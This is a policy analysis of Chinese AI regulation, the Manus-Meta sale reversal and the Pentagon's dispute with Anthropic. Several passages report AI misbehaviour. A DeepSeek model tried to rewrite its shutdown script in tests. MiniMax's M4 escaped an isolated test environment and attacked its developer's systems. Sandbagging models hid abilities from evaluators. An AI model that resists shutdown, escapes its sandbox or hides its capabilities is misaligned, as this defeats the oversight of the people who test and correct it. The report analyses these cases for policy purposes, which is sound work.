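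These figures show that filing has become routine in a very large market. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports more than 700 million generative AI users in China in June 2026, and 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields.

The filing figures don't show how strict the procedure is. The CAC's announcement doesn't include how many applications officials rejected or companies withdrew, or how often applicants had to fix a model and try again. The total would be 1,245 whether nearly every applicant passed on the first attempt or most failed several times. How thoroughly officials could review two filings a day depends on the size of their staff.

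Companies treat compliance as a burden. The Star reported that when the developer Zhipu AI listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, it warned investors that it had to comply with at least half a dozen AI regulations and could not be sure regulators would always find it compliant. This is modest evidence, because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of.

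### Enforcement

A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If the company breaks the rules, regulators apply the penalties in existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. If those laws contain no suitable penalty, the Interim Measures let officials issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. Officials can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. If a service provided from abroad breaks Chinese rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which would include blocking it.

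China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, mainly because of new industry-specific rules and a requirement to label AI-generated content. The labelling rule is easy to enforce because an official can see on a screen that a video lacks its label, whereas finding out whether a model could help someone attack a power grid takes experts weeks of work. A rise in labelling cases would therefore be weak evidence of how regulators handle more dangerous failures.

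Chinese regulators have held back an economically important product when they saw physical danger. Carmakers expected approval for some autonomous driving systems in 2025 and were preparing for mass production, but officials slowed the process after three students died in a Xiaomi car that was using assisted driving. But Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the New York Times that the Communist Party needs economic growth for its legitimacy and so doesn't want AI rules to scare away investment.

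Most of these powers apply to a service, so they weaken once a model runs outside the company's computers. The 2025 standard includes requirements meant to address this for models that run on phones and other devices. Users must activate the service through an official channel, and the device must carry a security module that checks the model's output against a list of keywords, keeps logs and downloads updates. This can work if the manufacturer controls the software, but someone who downloads open weights to a private computer can leave the module out.

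### Dangerous capabilities

None of the 31 risks is about hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control over an AI system. Assessors might still ask how to make nerve gas, because the list includes terrorism, harm to people's health and any other content that the law prohibits. But the model would pass by refusing to answer, and the assessors would not learn whether it could give correct instructions. A list of questions also could not measure whether a model can carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, as AISI's simulation does.

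TC260 already knew of these dangers. In its 2024 document, it told companies to pay close attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI for writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It attached no test to this instruction, and the 2025 standard omits the instruction, perhaps in order to include only requirements that an assessor could check.

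Singer pointed out that California requires companies to plan for a model escaping human control or causing a large number of deaths, while Chinese rules concentrate on information control and data protection. China can compel a company to test a chatbot before launch, but the required test leaves out the dangers that most concern frontier safety researchers.

The CAC could use its existing powers to close this gap, since companies already submit reports and answer inspectors' questions. Adding weapons and hacking to the question bank would be simple, but testers would also need models without safeguards, expert help and a lot of computing time. The pass mark would have to be stricter too, because even one usable recipe for a nerve agent is unacceptable, while an occasional biased answer may be tolerable.

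Officials appear to want broader testing. On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, drafted with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Released*, 2026). The framework is guidance and not a regulation. The new version widens the focus from individual technical steps to the whole chain of data, algorithms, models, applications and suppliers, and puts more emphasis on matching precautions to the level of risk.

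In China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies explained that the new approach combines companies' self-assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged that China urgently needs regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safeguards. By then, the 2025 standard's requirements that companies filter their data and check for backdoors had been in force for more than ten months. Wang's remark suggests that the ability to verify this work had not kept up with the rules.

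New rules could extend the state's reach, for example to models still in development, which the Interim Measures exempt. Officials can write such rules quickly; China Daily counts around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025.

China's leader, Xi Jinping, also warned party leaders at a study session in late January 2026 that China must not let AI "spiral out of control" and should act early to anticipate and prevent problems, according to The Star. The speech does not bind companies, but it may make it easier for officials to propose tests for loss of control.

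### DeepSeek and MiniMax hold back some weights

Chinese developers have begun to set their own limits on releasing dangerous models. They used to keep their safety work private. In September 2025, Digitimes relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks, but the company did not publish the scope or timing of the evaluations. Experts attributed this secrecy to Beijing's caution about AI risks and to companies' fear of damaging market confidence.

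On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. According to *DeepSeek Publishes AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu, 2026), the policy covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek assesses its online service and its downloadable weights separately, so approval for the online service does not permit it to publish the weights. It assigns each model a tier in each of the four areas, because a model that is average overall may still be unusually good at hacking.

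| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading proprietary models | Committee approval and documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below DeepSeek's red line |

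If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026). The company must also test every model it plans to publish without the filters that protect its online service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

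A recent experiment shows why that test is necessary. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, the safety organisation Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's filters and 12% with them (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Anyone running downloaded weights would face the higher rate. They could also train away the model's refusals, so a test that removes only the filters would still underestimate what an attacker could do.

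Another weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other developers have released. If a competitor publishes a more dangerous open-weight model, DeepSeek's next model can drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. If every developer judges its models this way, each release makes the next easier to justify, and the small risks accumulate, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

Outsiders will also find it hard to check whether DeepSeek follows its policy. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as security, law and product, and invites outside experts only when it sees a need. Decisions rest on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. According to ChinaTechNews, the company does not promise to publish its full analysis of an L3 model. DeepSeek has promised that the documentation of future models will describe the risks it evaluated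 and its reasons for publishing. Liu cautions that companies may not keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

MiniMax has already restricted its new flagship model, M4. In tests, the company found that M4 could break modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly reported breaking, and find serious unknown flaws in widely used software. M4 could also combine several weaknesses to escape from an isolated test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, published in the state-run Global Times, that MiniMax strengthened its own defences, limited some abilities in the public version and reserved them for a small group of approved Chinese research institutions. Ma also counts MiniMax among the companies that have delayed publishing the weights of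 their strongest models.

The 2025 standard did not require MiniMax to look for these abilities, and a competitor that did not look could pass the same test. The restriction may also be easy to undo once the public version's weights are available. If MiniMax has suppressed M4's hacking skills without removing them, a capable attacker might recover them by fine-tuning, as Taylor and colleagues did with their sandbagging models.

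## How Beijing directs private AI firms

Filing requirements give Chinese officials power over chatbots that serve the Chinese public. Officials use other means to influence who owns an AI company, where its researchers travel and whose chips it buys. The clearest example is Manus, a start-up that moved from Beijing to Singapore and sold itself to the US company Meta. The Chinese government then ordered both sides to undo the sale.

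### The Manus order

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research or coding with little supervision. Engineers at Butterfly Effect, a Beijing company, developed the early version, according to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for Chambers, a legal publisher. In spring 2025 the US venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, which moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore a few months later. On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

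China's commerce ministry responded on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the deal under the rules on export controls, technology transfer, outbound investment, cross-border data and acquisitions, but it never announced a finding under any of them. Export controls would have been hard to apply because, as Chambers notes, the most relevant entry in China's catalogue of restricted technologies covers speech and AI-interface technology only if it is specifically designed for Chinese or minority languages.

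In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore to Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The account comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. In Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman said he was unaware of the matter. Officials never published a legal basis for the bans. China's exit and entry law already let central government departments stop people from leaving if they might endanger national security, but it is unclear whether officials invoked it. Fortune (2026) reports that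 Beijing routinely bars people from leaving if they may face an investigation.

In a one-sentence order on 27 April, the NDRC prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and told the parties to unwind it. The office that issued the order handles security reviews of foreign investment under measures dating from 2021. *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), an analysis by the law firm O'Melveny, describes this as the first time China had used those measures to reverse a completed deal.

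It is not obvious how a Chinese law on foreign investment can apply when an American company buys a Singaporean one. The NDRC gave no reasons, but Chambers reconstructs the likely argument:

1. Chinese law defines foreign investment as investing in China "directly or indirectly", so a purchase abroad can count.
2. Manus's development began in Beijing, and in early 2025 Xiao still owned 28% of the company there.
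3. The NDRC wrote of the Manus "project" and named no company, which allowed it to treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale as one continuous matter.
4. The sale would have put that project under foreign control.

This reasoning makes it hard for a start-up to escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving its registration abroad. It also leaves founders unsure how strong a connection to China is enough to keep a company under that jurisdiction.

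Investment review had practical advantages for the government too. O'Melveny explains that export and data rules do not let officials reverse a change of ownership, while a competition case would have required evidence of harm and a published decision with reasons. Officials need not publish reasons for a security review decision, and Chinese law does not allow appeals. Companies can negotiate before a decision, and Chambers infers that a flat prohibition probably means talks failed. The NDRC has not disclosed whether any took place.

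Meta and Manus complied. In June, Meta cut Manus's staff off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In July, the Chinese technology company Tencent and Manus's early investors were planning to buy the start-up back for at least $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Tencent in talks to become Singapore-based AI startup Manus' largest shareholder* (2026). On 11 August, Manus announced that it would become independent again and that some users might lose data. It wrote that it had to do this "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (quoted in *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026).

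That same week, the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift the founders' travel ban. Regulators had told Manus that they would leave its business alone once the separation was complete, according to a summary in the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *China Reportedly Plans to Lift Travel Ban on Manus Founders*. A Chinese agency cannot transfer shares in a Singaporean company, but the company's two leading figures were in Beijing and under travel bans. The timing suggests that the bans helped enforce the order, though no official has confirmed this.

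Manus has recovered since Beijing reversed its sale to Meta. In October its parent company raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent and Boyu Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose title gives the sum in Singapore dollars. Beijing did not force the company to move back to China. By December both founders were free to travel, and Manus was recruiting a new team in Beijing while keeping its base and over 100 staff in Singapore (Lianhe Zaobao's *How Manus Slipped Free After Nearly a Year of Great-Power Rivalry* (2026)).

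### Travel, investment and chips

Beijing's other instruments mix published rules with instructions that outsiders know about only from the press.

| Instrument | Published rules | Informal instructions in press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | Exit bans for breaking export or technology-transfer rules, since September 2026 | Researchers hand their passports to employers; officials warn against visiting the US |
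| Investment | Security review of investment into China and, since July 2026, out of it | Named start-ups must refuse US money unless officials approve it |
| Chips | None that generally obliges private firms to buy Chinese chips | Officials press developers to use Huawei's chips and stop ordering some of Nvidia's |

The travel restrictions began before the Manus case. In a July 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan noted reports that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports because they had access to information that might count as state secrets. Authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, were reportedly also screening the company's potential investors and had told headhunters not to recruit its staff.

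After the Manus order, Bloomberg reported that the travel curbs had spread to other private AI companies. According to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, senior researchers hand their passports to their employer, which may describe this as company policy or government guidance. This leaves them no official decision to challenge. Officials reportedly fear that researchers will leak technical information abroad, or that the United States will detain executives as bargaining chips.

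The published rule offers somewhat more protection. Under China's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), in force since 15 September, central departments can bar citizens from leaving the country for breaking export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to contest the ban. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer is not sufficient grounds for a ban. But officials can withhold the notice if giving it might affect national security, which could exempt many AI cases. The regulation also sets no maximum length for this kind of ban, although it limits two other kinds to three years.

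The restrictions on US investment are less formal. In April 2026 the NDRC and other agencies told several private technology firms to reject American capital in funding rounds unless officials explicitly approved it, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026). The start-ups Moonshot AI and StepFun received this guidance. Regulators had also decided on similar limits for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Reuters first reported that they had told the company about the limits, then removed that claim in a correction.

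Published rules now govern some overseas deals by AI firms. A regulation on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026 and created a security review for deals that may affect national security. The law firm Freshfields notes that the regulation covers later transfers and disposals of assets as well as the first investment. Another firm, Mayer Brown (2026), warns that founders' presence in China, even if temporary, may be enough to bring a deal under the regulation. A start-up planning to repeat Manus's move abroad would therefore face a review of the move as well as the sale. When the two firms wrote, the government had not yet specified the thresholds and procedures.

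These measures appear to have discouraged other founders. Start-ups have cancelled plans to move abroad or raise Western money, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The Next Web reports that Moonshot is considering moving its legal home back to mainland China. US policy may also explain some of this caution. The US Treasury restricts American investment in Chinese AI and, according to Lianhe Zaobao, investigated Benchmark's stake in Manus. A Chinese start-up can therefore lose American investors without any instruction from Beijing.

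The evidence of pressure over chips also comes mainly from the press. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips instead of chips from the US company Nvidia. After persistent technical problems, DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's only to run the model. A month later the newspaper reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. In November 2025 Reuters reported guidance requiring state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips, which is easier to enforce because the state provides the funding.

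It is hard to tell how much this pressure slowed DeepSeek. Singer and Sheehan attributed the same model's possible delay to a shortage of advanced chips, whose export the United States was restricting. Both explanations could be right, because a company that cannot buy enough Nvidia chips has its own reasons to try Huawei's.

### Party committees and golden shares

The Communist Party also has organisations inside private companies. China's Company Law requires companies to let party organisations operate, and the party's constitution calls for one in any workplace with at least three party members. In a private company, the organisation's formal role is to guide the firm, supervise its compliance with the law and carry out party policy, whereas in a state-owned enterprise it discusses and decides major matters. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance all have party committees. Such committees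 are so common that their existence is little guide to how closely the party directs a particular company.

A golden share is a small state shareholding, typically 1%, that carries special rights such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. The best-documented cases among AI developers are ByteDance and Alibaba. In 2021 a state-owned company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and obtained one of its three board seats. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund set up by the CAC had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou.

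Both stakes are in businesses that distribute news, video or other media, which is consistent with the party's interest in controlling information. The stakes alone do not give the state a vote on how ByteDance trains its Doubao models or how Alibaba trains its Qwen models. Not every state investment is a golden share. The developer Zhipu AI raised money from several city governments' funds in 2025, but a fund that buys ordinary shares has only an ordinary shareholder's rights.

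### Does Beijing simply command its AI companies?

The case for strong central control also draws on events before the Manus order. Between 2020 and 2022 the government blocked the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing days before it was due, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry. Singer and Sheehan cite these events as evidence that Beijing will accept large economic losses to assert its authority. Dylan Loh, a scholar at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, similarly said the Manus order showed that China's leaders were ready to act and "securitise the AI space" (NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026)).

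Companies may also obey without receiving an order. Geopolitechs' *NDRC's Manus Decision and China's CFIUS*, which compares China's investment reviews with those of the US committee CFIUS, explains that companies often sound out Chinese regulators while designing a deal, and change or abandon it if the answer is discouraging. Counting only public prohibitions therefore understates the government's influence. Singer and Sheehan similarly expected AI companies to become more reluctant to depart from the party's unwritten preferences as the companies drew more attention from officials.

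But the same two scholars reject the idea of constant, uniform control. They divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods:

| Period | Beijing's view of its position | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind in AI, with steady growth | Heavy investment and little regulation |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Strong in AI and economically confident | Crackdown on technology companies and new rules on algorithms |
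| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shocked by ChatGPT, with a weak economy | Looser rules to help companies catch up |
| From early 2025 | Confident in AI after DeepSeek's success, but still economically weak | Uncertain, with early signs of tighter control |

Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens its control of AI firms when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens it when it feels strong. The travel and investment restrictions of 2026 fit this pattern, but they only weakly support the theory. In the latest period, Beijing's confidence favors tighter control while economic weakness favors looser control, so Singer and Sheehan could have explained looser rules just as easily.

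Companies have also changed the government's mind. The CAC softened its 2023 draft rules on training data after scholars published objections and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The title of legal scholar Zhang Linghan's analysis of the rules, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," summarizes the argument for regulatory restraint.

Rivalry between ministries helped the companies. The science ministry led AI policy until about 2020, when the CAC overtook it by concentrating on control of information. As the economy weakened, the NDRC gained influence and pushed for assessments of how new rules would affect growth and business confidence. It signed the final 2023 rules directly after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies, and signing order indicates rank in Chinese politics. But three years later the NDRC issued the Manus order, so it is not simply the companies'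 ally against the CAC.

Local governments have their own interests. Provinces compete for AI companies with subsidies and research parks, and Liaoning aims to build a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. They therefore have reason to protect a successful local company from rules that would slow it down. But local and central aims can coincide, as when Zhejiang's officials shielded DeepSeek from investors and recruiters.

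On this evidence, Beijing can stop a company much more easily than it can steer one. Manus left China and sold itself without permission. Officials began examining the sale within days, and four months later a one-sentence order was enough to undo it. Officials could press DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, but they could not make the training work. If Beijing simply commanded its companies, Manus's founders would have asked permission first, and officials would not have needed to reverse the sale. Other founders will probably ask permission now that they have seen the sale reversed.

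### Whether this power has made models safer

The Manus order did not require any change to the agent. Officials did not publish a test that the agent had failed, and no test result would have allowed Meta to keep it. The separation from Meta changed who owned and profited from the technology, and Manus released version 2.0 soon afterwards. Loh describes the government's aim as preventing the loss of talent, data and capital. This aim concerns the economic side of national security and has little to do with whether an AI agent might harm its users.

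The other instruments have similar aims. Passport controls keep technical knowledge in China, investment approval keeps out American owners, and pressure over chips builds a domestic chip industry. Chinese developers still publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so people abroad can run a model whose developers may not be free to travel. Restricting travel while allowing weights to be published makes sense if Beijing mainly wants to protect the knowledge needed to build the next model, but less sense as a way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

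Travel limits could make models less safe. The Next Web notes that they complicate international collaboration, and researchers who cannot travel will find it harder to compare safety tests or discuss failures with foreign colleagues. On the other hand, closely monitoring staff and investors might make it harder for a foreign government or criminal group to steal an unreleased model, though neither effect has been measured.

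State encouragement has had some influence on safety. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, sixteen Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those that developers worldwide had made at a summit in Seoul. A few weeks later, a network of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Singer and Sheehan find its claim of strong government support credible. But the commitments are voluntary, and government support does not give the association the power to make companies submit models for testing.

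The NDRC could use its existing leverage for safety, for example by approving a foreign investment only if the developer let independent experts test its next model for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. The investment review measures already allow conditional approval, so this requirement might not need a new law if officials could present the danger as a threat to national security. It would apply only to companies that wanted foreign money, so a developer with enough Chinese investors could avoid it.

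## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government is a major customer of American AI companies and can use its purchasing power to influence them. In early 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic lift two restrictions on military use of its Claude models. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed about whether the Pentagon had acted lawfully.

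### The contract and the ultimatum

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts of their later dispute, most of which both sides accept. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave its commercial customers. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

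Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two prohibitions, so it relied on the military to keep to the contract. Once it has supplied a model for the Pentagon's systems, it cannot read the users' prompts, alter the model or switch it off.

In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

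In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

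Trump announced his order to federal agencies more than an hour before the deadline, allowing a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The date the contract ended is less clear. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company in March, but government lawyers later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

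The Pentagon could threaten far more of Anthropic's revenue than its own contract was worth. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because other companies might drop Claude to protect their own government business. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to defence.

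### Could the Defense Production Act force a company to change its model?

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require a company to accept government orders that promote national defence and to fill them before other customers' orders. In 2020 Trump used it to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators. A company that wilfully disobeys can face a fine, and its managers can face prison. The Biden administration used another part of the Act to make AI developers report on their models.

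Hegseth could have used the Act to demand two quite different things from Anthropic:

- **The same model on new terms.** This would require no engineering, because the two restrictions existed only in the contract. But Commerce Department rules normally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its restrictions were such terms, and the government could reply that the rules let the Commerce Department override this exception.
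- **A retrained model.** If Claude itself refused to select targets, a new contract would not help, and the Pentagon would need Anthropic to train it differently. The same rules let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The government's case would therefore be weaker here.

Hegseth did not carry out this threat, so the courts did not have to decide how far the Act reaches. The threat still hurt the government's case, because using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before the Pentagon labelled it a danger. It makes little sense to force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software, though the two positions are not strictly contradictory, since a military can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

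### What the designation does

Hegseth's formal decision, dated 3 March, relied on two laws. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, weapons or the command of forces. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives the defence department and other federal agencies a similar power.

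Congress passed the law behind section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that global supply chains would expose military networks to attack. In a typical threat, a foreign manufacturer would hide malicious code in a router. The section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services and terrorists. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials typically give the label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

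The designation also restricts the Pentagon's contractors. A company that writes targeting software for the military cannot build Claude into it, but the law does not stop the company from using Claude to answer its other customers' emails. Hegseth and Trump announced much broader restrictions than the law imposes.

| Measure | Whom it restricted | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Every federal agency, including those with no role in defence | The California court ruled that agencies had acted unlawfully in carrying it out |
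| Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic | Any company doing business with the military, even in unrelated work | The government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers of national security systems | Unlawful, according to the California court |
| Exclusion under the 2018 Act | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | Lawful, according to the federal appeals court in Washington; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

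### Who should decide how the military uses a model?

The government's main argument is that a company has no democratic mandate to limit what the armed forces do. Voters elect the president, who commands those forces, and Congress decides what they may lawfully do. If every supplier added its own limits, commanders would have to check terms of service as well as the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. The Pentagon also argued that military policy or legislation already covered Anthropic's two concerns, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*.

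Officials also worried about delay. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either restriction. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a military cannot plan reliably if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. The offer of exceptions made this problem worse because it would have involved Anthropic in live operations. A flat prohibition would have avoided that, but it would also have left the Pentagon with no way around the restriction in an emergency.

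Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that his company understood where its models fail. That is a strong argument about autonomous weapons, since a manufacturer can reasonably refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. It is weaker on surveillance, because part of Anthropic's objection was that the law had not caught up with the technology, and updating the law is Congress's job.

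Anthropic was entitled to refuse the work whether or not it was right about surveillance. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and both sides agree that the Pentagon was free to switch. Switching would have let elected officials choose how to use AI without punishing Anthropic. The government replied that Claude could still reach its systems through subcontractors. That could justify restricting contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work, but not in their unrelated business.

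The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI accepted its demands, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Canadian Lawyer. OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater". A technical safeguard can block some requests without the supplier being consulted, but its protection depends on what it blocks. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, who signed in a personal capacity.

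### The California court rules for Anthropic

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the two laws have different review procedures (Mayer Brown, 2026). On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's ban and the section 3252 designation. On 8 April, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 Act. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain while other agencies continued to use it.

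Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August, with four main reasons:

1. The government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
2. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations before the government acted, which violated its right to due process.
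3. Section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, and a supplier that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description.
4. Hegseth skipped required safeguards. He did not tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the official negotiating the contract, instead of the under secretary for intelligence.

The government's technical argument also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to deployed models, government lawyers argued instead that the company might deliver a sabotaged new version. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use with prompts that resemble real tasks. Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that such tests would miss sabotage.

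The worry about sabotage is more plausible than this thin record suggests. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, evaluators struggled to tell altered models from harmless ones, even with far more access than prompting allows. But any AI supplier could hide something in a model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other opaque models, which left a lack of trust as its only reason for singling out Anthropic.

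Officials' behaviour made that distrust hard to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. But she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

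### The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon

Lin's ruling did not affect the exclusion under the 2018 Act. In early September Michael wrote on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a national security risk covered by the Act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority considered the defence secretary responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk.

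Katsas had indicated his view at a hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he asked Anthropic's lawyer to set aside the political rhetoric and the supposed kill switch, and said of the Pentagon, "They still have this concern, right? The model is unpredictable." The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust and warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

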